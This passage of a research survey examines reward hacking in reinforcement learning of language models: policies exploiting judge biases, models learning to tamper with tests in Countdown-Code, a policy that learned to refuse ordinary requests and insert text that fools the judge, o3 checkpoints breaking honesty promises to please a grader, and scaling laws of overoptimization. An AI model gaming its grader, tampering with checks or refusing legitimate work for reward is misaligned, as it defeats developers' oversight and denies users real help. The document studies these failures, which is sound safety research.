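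The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs and never did in the other two. Wang and colleagues place the onset between steps 68 and 478. They date it from when the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the total reward had diverged from the rubric score, so the policy must have first produced the feature earlier.

The policy exploited each flaw in the judge on only one of the two sets of tasks, though the flaw was present in both. When the judge gave a bonus for a certain tone, the policy exploited it by step 68 on the health questions but never on the instruction-following tasks. When the bonus was for a certain format, the policy began exploiting it at step 301 on the instruction-following tasks but never did so on the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unexploited features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find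 them in time, though they did not test this by making the features more common.

Among the six exploited features, those with higher odds ratios in the first 60 steps tended to take over sooner. This ratio is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer had it. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones, much like a positive conditional advantage. The features with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 took 478 and 460 steps to take over, the one with 0.86 took 301, and the three with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 took between 68 and 116.

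The pattern is clear but comes from only six runs with one small model. The ratio also leaves out how common a feature is, which the arithmetic above suggests should matter at least as much. The policy was already receiving the bonus during those 60 steps, so for the feature that took over at step 68, the ratio partly measures the takeover itself.

Once exploitation had begun, the feature spread quickly in five of the six runs. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A larger bonus did not help much. Going from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A policy can thus find an error but exploit it slowly because it can't reliably repeat what it found.

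All six policies finished with lower scores on their task's benchmark than a policy trained without the bonus. The three trained on instruction-following scored 23.7% to 27.3%, below the 31.7% they started with. Of the three trained on health questions, only one finished below its starting score.

### Prior exposure to cheating

A policy's behavior before reinforcement learning determines which of the verifier's errors it will find. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and a test in a second file checks it, but the model can edit both files. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward on whether the model solved the original puzzle, so the researchers could tell exactly when the model cheated.

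They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the same loophole was available to them throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They kept only the solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. But the test also passed some solutions in which o4-mini had cheated when it could not solve the puzzle. These made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

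After this fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. During reinforcement learning, cheating began to rise within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated in 80% to 90% of their answers. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The examples also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always tampered with the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating without examples, altered the puzzle.

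To isolate the effect of exposure, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. More exposure led to earlier cheating in all three models, and to more cheating eventually in the two Qwen models. In one Qwen model, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% after 5% exposure and at roughly half after 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every exposure level.

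The proportion of bad examples may matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on nearly 200 cheating solutions among 15,600, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The comparison is loose because the larger dataset also contained many more honest solutions to the puzzles.

These results show how a policy can learn to exploit a verifier's rare errors that it would not have found on its own. The stronger model finds outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the policy is then fine-tuned on them. Filtering with the verifier cannot remove these examples, since they are the ones it gets wrong. Lyu and colleagues' policy depended on earlier fine-tuning in the same way.

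The rate of discovery depends on the models and on how hard the loophole is to hit, so two in eight is not a general rate. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four other environments with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. On the number puzzle, discovery looks dependable when the model has been shown examples of cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating, and the model soon learned to exploit the test under ordinary reinforcement learning.

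### Errors that the gold judge shares

In the number puzzle, a program can compute the true reward. For open-ended tasks, the gold reward usually comes from another judge, and the policy may find errors that this judge shares with the one used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which compared judges that score directly with judges that reason first. They trained both kinds from smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of their gold judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b.

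On a static test, judges that scored directly and judges that reasoned were about equally good. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Policies trained against the direct judges earned ever higher rewards, but their gold scores eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

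Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests and add text that led the judge to treat refusing as right. The proxy and gold rewards had risen together during training, which would usually count as success. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter the trick, but it still worked.

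The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies that started from two other models did worse there, so the result does not show that every policy will find an error that also works on other judges.

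The late, steep rise is consistent with the policy finding an error by chance and training then quickly reinforcing its use. The policy had sampled at least 700,000 answers before the rise began, so a run that ended before then would have shown no sign of it.

The small judges probably inherited some of the gold judge's errors. The successful ones were trained on its written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without that reasoning, its agreement was nearly the same, at 85.1, but the policies trained against it showed the usual rise in proxy reward with poor gold scores. Inherited errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

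A comparison of proxy and gold rewards can therefore miss the errors that are most widely shared, so the gaps that Huang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o may be smaller than the true gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues' count of wrong credits likewise leaves out any error that even one member of their panel missed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a gold judge from a different model family than the training judge, which should reduce the overlap in their errors, but still cautions that the gold judge is not ground truth.

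### Whether training makes a model aim at the grader

The searches described so far could all have been blind, with the policy finding each error by chance and repeating it because the error earned reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) investigates whether reinforcement learning also produces models that try to work out what the grader rewards. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

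Ordinary behaviour cannot reveal whether a model pursues the intended goal or the grader's approval, because both lead to the same actions whenever they agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict by fine-tuning copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the roles are reversed. If the copies then behave differently in the way the documents imply, beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

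They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
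| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, when the documents set the grader against users or developers, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose over the run on average. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, their effect changed little. This is evidence against the possibility that the difference widened only because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents.

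The finding may not extend to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so the two results are compatible, but they don't establish which features of training produce reward-seeking.

The variety of training may affect whether the optimizer finds a verifier's errors. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a formal framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

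Suppose a policy samples a million answers, and each environment has its own flaw, which the policy exploits once in 100,000 answers. Also once in 100,000 answers, the policy tries to work out what the grader checks, a strategy that earns reward in every environment. With a single environment, the policy exploits the flaw about ten times and uses the general strategy about ten times. With the million answers split across a hundred environments, each environment gets only 10,000, and the policy has less than a 10% chance of exploiting any particular flaw even once. It still uses the general strategy about ten times in total, and each success makes that strategy more likely in all hundred environments.

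*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, however rare it was at the start. But variety gives the same advantage to any widely useful skill, including arithmetic and careful reasoning. It favours reward-seeking in particular only if guessing what the grader will accept earns more reward, or is easier to learn, than getting good at the tasks.

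### From chance discovery to directed search

If a model does aim at its grader, the frequency of an error in its ordinary answers no longer shows how soon training will find it. Let a be the share of answers in which the model tries to work out what the verifier accepts, and g the chance that such an attempt hits a given error. With f as the error's frequency in all other answers,

frequency of the error = (1 − a) × f + a × g

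Suppose an error has an f of one in 100,000 and one attempt in a hundred would hit it. If the model makes such attempts in 1% of its answers, the error is about 11 times as common as it would be by chance. If training raises that share to 50%, the error appears in one answer in 200. A policy sampling 8,192 answers per step would then produce it about 40 times per step, instead of once every 12 steps by chance.

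The search would also carry over from one verifier to the next. When the developer replaces the verifier, a policy that has learned to look for flaws keeps its high a, while a policy that learned one trick by chance has to start again if the new verifier lacks the flaw it exploited. Training then begins to resemble the adversarial effect, in which something with its own goal works against the measure. A static test on another model's outputs would measure f but miss the larger term.

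Finding one error by chance may even lead a policy to search for others. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Opposite beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the trained version. Learning to exploit particular flaws had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general. But that training was meant to produce cheating, and a policy that learns one exploit by accident may change much less.

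None of these experiments measures g. The documents gave the models a belief about the grader's preference, and the models only had to act on it. Finding an unknown flaw in a real verifier is harder, and nobody has shown that the late o3 checkpoints were better at it than the early ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that models with such motivations will arise, partly because some training techniques can let well-intentioned models earn just as much reward.

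Models that think about graders also sometimes guess wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes cases where a model recognized a safety test but wrongly concluded that the grader would reward following a dangerous instruction. A wrong guess during training earns less reward, though, so further training should tend to correct it.

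## Whether higher measured accuracy brings robustness

A developer who cannot predict which errors a policy will find could look for a verifier that makes fewer errors, but whether this helps depends on which errors remain. Researchers studying image classifiers faced this problem before language models became common, because attackers were already searching for images that the classifiers would mislabel.

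### Image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as cat or truck. Its clean accuracy is the share of natural test images it gets right, and its adversarial accuracy is the share it gets right after an attacker alters each image slightly. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) defines an adversarial example as an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it lies within a small distance of one it gets right. People usually cannot see the alteration, so the correct label stays the same. A classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy can have an adversarial accuracy near zero.

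Tsipras and colleagues (2018) explained this with a toy model in which a classifier relies on many weak features. In a version with invented numbers, each image has a label of +1 or −1 and 10,000 features. Each feature is 0.02 times the label plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all the features cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

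Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.04 towards the wrong label. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise, but they all point the same way, so they don't cancel. The average moves from about 0.02 on the right side of zero to the same distance on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. Shifts of the same size in random directions would leave accuracy at 97.7%, so a test on slightly noisy images would not reveal the weakness.

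Suppose the images also have one strong feature, which equals the label 90% of the time and the opposite of the label otherwise. A shift of 0.04 cannot change the feature's sign.

| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature only | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 22,500 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Ranking these classifiers by clean accuracy would exactly reverse their order of robustness. The weak features carry information, so training for clean accuracy uses them. A judge that adds up many weak signs of a good answer, such as its length, tone and layout, could have the same weakness.

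Making a classifier robust is possible, but progress has been slow. Zhang and Sun discuss certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof shows that no alteration within a given distance can cause an error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The training methods that provide these guarantees considerably lower accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy, because some images are ambiguous and requiring one answer for a whole neighbourhood of images increases the ambiguity.

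A certificate guarantees a minimum level of robustness. Developers who test a language-model judge with adversarial answers have no such guarantee, because a failed attack shows only that one particular search found nothing.

### How far the analogy goes

An image attacker keeps the correct label fixed, so every successful attack is a classifier error. A policy trained against a verifier can also raise its score by giving correct answers. A verifier with very low adversarial accuracy might therefore still train a good policy if correct answers are easier to find than the verifier's errors. This protection weakens as the policy runs out of problems it can learn to solve.

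Image attackers often have the further advantage of access to the classifier's parameters. This lets them calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the wrong category more likely. A policy in training receives only the scores of the answers it samples. In the toy model, a single gradient gives the right direction for all 10,000 features. Shifting every feature by 0.04 in a random direction typically moves the average by only 0.0004, while reversing the verdict on a typical image takes a move of 0.02, so best-of-n would practically never succeed. But a search that learned from each attempt could change one feature at a time, record the score, and find every direction after 10,000 tries. Reinforcement learning also learns from its attempts, though less systematically.

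However, a verifier that resists gradient attacks may still fail when a policy is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of process reward models, which score each step of an argument. One of these models withstood gradient attacks, but a policy trained against it learned to exploit it. The study also found that 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers, which means much of the gain had come from wording.

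A policy can also change its output more than the analogy with image attacks suggests. An image attack usually limits the change to each pixel, whereas a policy can replace its whole answer, as Huang and colleagues' policy did when it began writing gibberish. A limit on KL divergence still allows this in a small share of answers. In the toy model, the classifier with the strong feature keeps its 90% accuracy when shifts are limited to 0.04, but an attacker who could shift that feature by more than 1 would reduce the accuracy to zero. Adversarial accuracy therefore holds only for the kind of search used to measure it.

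Image classifiers show that accuracy on ordinary inputs is a different property from resistance to a search for inputs that fool the classifier. They don't show how closely the two are correlated in the verifiers used to train language models. Measuring that requires training runs with different verifiers.

### Judges of different accuracy

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a test of verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. It contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The answers come from 22 language models, and at least two people labelled each one. A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 answers on which five good judges split three to two.

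They then used four language-model judges and a rule-based checker as rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi interpret the results as showing that training with the two less accurate judges made the model worse, while training with the two more accurate ones improved it.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | Policy after training |
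|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.95% | 33.9% | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 84.3% | Better |

This is good evidence that static accuracy matters, but it conflicts with what the theory of random errors predicts. VerifyBench has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a judge's J (TPR − FPR) equals 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B. Random errors at that level should only have slowed the policy's progress, yet the policy got worse. The judge therefore probably either erred more often on the policy's answers than on VerifyBench, or made errors that were easier to exploit than random ones.

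The experiment cannot show how accurate a judge needs to be, because none of the four scored between 81.1% and 92%. The less accurate judges were also the smaller models, so they may have been easier to fool for reasons that their accuracy scores do not reflect.

Yan and colleagues also tested verifiers as filters. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write 64 solutions to each problem in two training sets, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the solutions that a verifier accepted. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b gave consistently better results than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 73.05% on VerifyBench. Static accuracy should predict a verifier's usefulness well here, because the solutions came from a fixed model that never learned from the verdicts.

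Judges with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary samples can differ greatly under attack. On VerifyBench, GPT-4o scores 93.15% and Qwen2.5-72B scores 92.35%. In another study, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave judges worthless answers such as a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of them on average, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and prompts, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two judges do differ more on VerifyBench-Hard, where GPT-4o scores 72.6% and Qwen2.5-72B scores 62.4%, although its answers were not designed to fool a judge.

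### More accurate checkers, small gains

xVerify-3B, which stayed close to the gold reward in Huang and colleagues' experiments, belongs to a family of models designed to check final answers. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such models on about 43,000 labelled examples. On their test set, a 3-billion-parameter version was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. But Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as a training reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

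Much of the 31-point gap in accuracy comes from the test set's multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions, on which Math-Verify does badly. On the mathematics questions alone, the two verifiers scored 96.2% and 86.7%.

The remaining gap of about ten points may also matter less than it seems. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and a policy can learn to avoid this. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their final answers in the box that it looks for. Math-Verify then makes fewer errors on the policy's answers than it did on the test, so its static accuracy understates its accuracy under optimization, and the more accurate verifier has fewer errors left to correct.

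Math-Verify's accuracy also depends heavily on who chose the test, and why.

| Test | How the researchers chose the answers | Math-Verify's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify test set, mathematics only | Answers from 15 models | 86.7% |
| xVerify test set, all questions | Answers from 15 models | 65.9% |
| VerifyBench | One correct and one wrong per question | 67.0% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Five language-model judges disagreed | 76.0% |
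| Principia VerifyBench | Math-Verify and another judge disagreed | 6.0% |

The last row comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which selected 168 cases where Math-Verify and a judge based on OpenAI's o3 gave different verdicts. Math-Verify was usually wrong, while another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the correct labels 95.2% of the time. The 6% figure provides almost no information about Math-Verify's accuracy on typical answers, because the selection left out every case that Math-Verify and the o3 judge both got right.

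The paper also compared verifiers in training, using the same small Qwen model on two sets of problems. A strong model-based verifier made much more difference on the set whose answers were harder to check. This fits the xVerify result, since a better checker adds little where a simple one already handles most answers.

### A less accurate judge that trained a better policy

RewardBench, a widely used test, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares leading models from the RewardBench rankings with a judge that works from a checklist. A language model writes a list of yes-or-no requirements for each instruction. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then scores an answer from 0 to 100 on each requirement, and a program checks some of the requirements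 that code can verify. The reward is a weighted average of the scores.

Gupta and Joshi note that the checklist judge is less accurate on RewardBench than specialized reward models but trains better policies. It was the only method in the comparison that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the policy's average rose from 77.3 to 78.6 with the checklist but fell to 76.0 with Skywork, the reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench. However, Skywork did clearly better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

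The checklist seems to account for the improvement. When the same judge scored answers without one, the policy ended at 75.2 on IFEval. A checklist directs the judge to the requirements of each instruction, and IFEval measures whether answers meet such requirements, whereas RewardBench covers a broader range of preferences.

The experiment is a weak test of robustness, however. Viswanathan and colleagues collected two answers to each instruction from the original model, scored them once, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The judge scored no new answers during training, so the model could not search for the judge's errors as it could in reinforcement learning. Even so, in early experiments the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and added to every checklist a requirement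 that the answer address the request directly.

### Benchmarks and their correlation with results

Studies that compare many reward models give clearer evidence. In these studies, benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of other optimization methods. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher accuracy on its test produced larger gains from best-of-n in programming and mathematics.

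Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also report a strong correlation in *RewardBench 2*. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. This is nearly the same task as best-of-4 selection, so the correlation is not surprising. It also agrees with Gui and colleagues' finding that ordinary ranking accuracy identified the reward models that were unsafe for selecting among up to 32 draws.

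Malik and colleagues describe the benchmark as only a helpful signal for training. The policy could turn out much worse when it and the reward model were not built from the same base model, so Malik and colleagues warn against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score. Testing the reward model alone could not reveal this effect, because it depends on which policy the reward model is paired with.

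The choice of benchmark also affects how well measured accuracy predicts a policy's results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using prompts in several languages. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. The researchers designed the second benchmark and also chose the tasks for judging the policies, so other developers may see a weaker correlation. The result still shows that a weak correlation can come from testing the wrong subject rather than from a general failure of static tests.

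The clearest failure is in *R-Align* (2026), which compared two judges that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They had similar accuracy on three standard benchmarks, and each was used as the reward to train the same Qwen3-8B policy in the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, with lower average scores across general tasks, science, programming and following instructions. One pair of judges cannot show how often judges with similar accuracy differ this much when used as rewards. The paper proposes a benchmark for checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, since a judge can choose the better answer for a bad reason. Such a judge would stay accurate only as long as the bad reason happened to coincide with better answers.

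### Why selection and training can favour different verifiers

Best-of-n with few draws chooses among answers much like those in a benchmark, while training can make a rare error common. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly but scores the best answer only 0.001 higher than the worst. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, and best-of-n always picks the best answer drawn. But under a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst by only 1%. A less accurate reward model with larger gaps could easily train a better policy. The effect is weaker with algorithms that rescale the rewards within each group of answers.

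Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some wrong rankings do no harm in training, and that a few help. For example, putting two bad answers in the wrong order matters far less than scoring a bad answer above all the good ones. The paper develops versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by expected harm. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

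### The range over which accuracy predicts

Static accuracy separates bad verifiers from good ones much better than it ranks the good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage point of error in a verifier lowers the policy's true performance by half a point, and that finding an exploit lowers it by 20 points. Ordinary errors then make a difference of 17 points between verifiers with accuracies of 61% and 95%, nearly as much as an exploit. Between verifiers at 92% and 95%, they make a difference of 1.5 points, so the better choice depends almost entirely on which verifier the policy can exploit.

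Developers now often choose among verifiers whose scores fall within that narrow range. Of the 29 verifiers that Yan and colleagues tested, 14 scored between 92% and 96% on VerifyBench. The same 14 scored between 62.4% and 87.9% on the harder test, so it could be more useful for choosing among them. Yan and colleagues used only two of the 14 as training rewards, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. Both improved the policy, even though their scores on the harder test were almost 12 points apart.

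## Whether limiting optimization or improving the verifier keeps the gap small

A developer who can't tell which of two accurate verifiers a policy will exploit can still try to limit the damage. The simplest way is to stop optimizing before the gold reward falls. The developer can also make the verifier more conservative, retrain it as the policy changes, or, for some tasks, use a checker that never accepts a wrong answer.

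### How much optimization a reward model can bear

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Their gold reward model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and fitted curves to the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

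best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. A larger a makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger b makes the decline start earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the extremal effect, and found that b shrank smoothly as the proxies grew.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the KL divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gain is a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles the largest gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. With b = 0.1, it comes at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, so nobody using best-of-n would see a decline.

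Both curves are also flat near the top. Stopping at half the ideal divergence keeps 91% of the largest best-of-n gain, and going to twice the ideal keeps 83%. For reinforcement learning, the figures are 95% and 92%. A developer therefore needs to know only roughly where the peak is, but the gain falls to zero at four times the ideal divergence for best-of-n and at about seven times for reinforcement learning.

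Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. The exact form of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted that curve to results from methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d.

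Gao and colleagues also found some support for static tests. They suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. The same gold model labeled the held-out comparisons and judged the outcome, so the test measured the kind of quality that mattered.

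Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, so a developer might find the stopping point with a small policy and apply it to a larger one. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

The usual way to limit optimization is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. As shown earlier, a KL limit can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed.

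Mukherjee and colleagues, following work on best-of-n by Audrey Huang and others, instead limit the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs, which restricts rare answers more tightly. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gave 1% of its output to answers that the original model writes once in a billion tries. Those answers became ten million times as likely, so the average ratio is about 100,000. A limit of 10, roughly the average ratio under best-of-20, would keep such answers to about one in 10,000 outputs, and average reward would rise by about 0.1 instead of 10. However, the limit restricts rare correct answers just as tightly.

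Mukherjee and colleagues show that if the verifier only accepts or rejects, loosening this limit eventually has no further effect. Under rejection sampling, accuracy then stays at the precision ceiling described earlier.

The gap also depends on how a search uses the verifier. Some methods check every step of an answer with a verifier, which lets small errors compound. A verifier that wrongly approves 1% of steps will let a bad step into about 40% of 50-step answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that a search that sometimes backtracks is more robust to such errors.

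### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of all answers is relevant, and the original policy chooses among these without regard to quality.

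The proof has one argument for the budget and one for the data. Raising the average of a normally distributed quantity by Δ takes a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so K nats can buy a gain of at most σ√(2K). As for the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they contain no information about any other answer. Picking an answer from outside the data therefore yields average quality. The best a policy can do is pick the best relevant answer among those compared. There are at most about 2pM of these, and the highest of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. That gives

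gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full order. The policy then picks the best of a random group of about e^K relevant answers, which keeps it within K nats. When M and K are large, the gain is at least about 1/√2 of the upper limit. Noisy comparisons can reduce the gain but don't change the form of the law.

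Under this law, the achievable gain grows slowly with extra data. Squaring the number of comparisons M, from a thousand to a million, doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8. This doubles the useful budget but raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward best-of-n reached at any n. The square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, or about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained only 57%.

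For that proxy, however, a straight line in ln M fit almost exactly as well as the square root. The two are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the experiment's range. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training under a KL penalty, not reinforcement learning itself.

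The law levels off as K grows, while Gao and colleagues' curves fall. These results are consistent because the law describes the best policy within a budget, which need not use the whole budget, whereas Gao and colleagues tracked policies that kept optimizing the same proxy. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer without one could not do.

Their proof also assumes an unusually well-behaved proxy that scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer that appears in none of them gets the average score. With such a proxy, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward at any level of optimization. A real reward model can give unfamiliar answers very high scores, and the gold reward falls when the policy learns to produce those answers.

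### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Pessimistic scoring is meant to prevent this by lowering an answer's score when the estimate is uncertain. One way to measure the uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and see how much their scores differ. The developer can then use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grows with the differences.

In the earlier example of answer length, quality peaked at 200 words, but a straight line fitted to shorter answers kept rising. Suppose an ensemble contains that line and a curve that happens to be right. At 400 words the line gives a score of 8.92 and the curve gives 0, so the lower score is 0. The lower score is highest at 200 words, where quality also peaks. But if every member is a straight line fitted to a different sample of the same answers, all of them slope upwards, and even the lowest score keeps rising with length.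 An ensemble therefore protects only against errors on which its members disagree.

Aouad and colleagues cite three studies as showing that ensembles or pessimism can reduce overoptimization: Coste and others (2024), Eisenstein and others (2023), and Audrey Huang and others (2025). Eisenstein and others note in their title that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also describe a theoretical result from Banghua Zhu and others (2023) that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. The guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover the right answers well enough. Where they don't, a pessimistic verifier will mark down good new answers along with bad ones.

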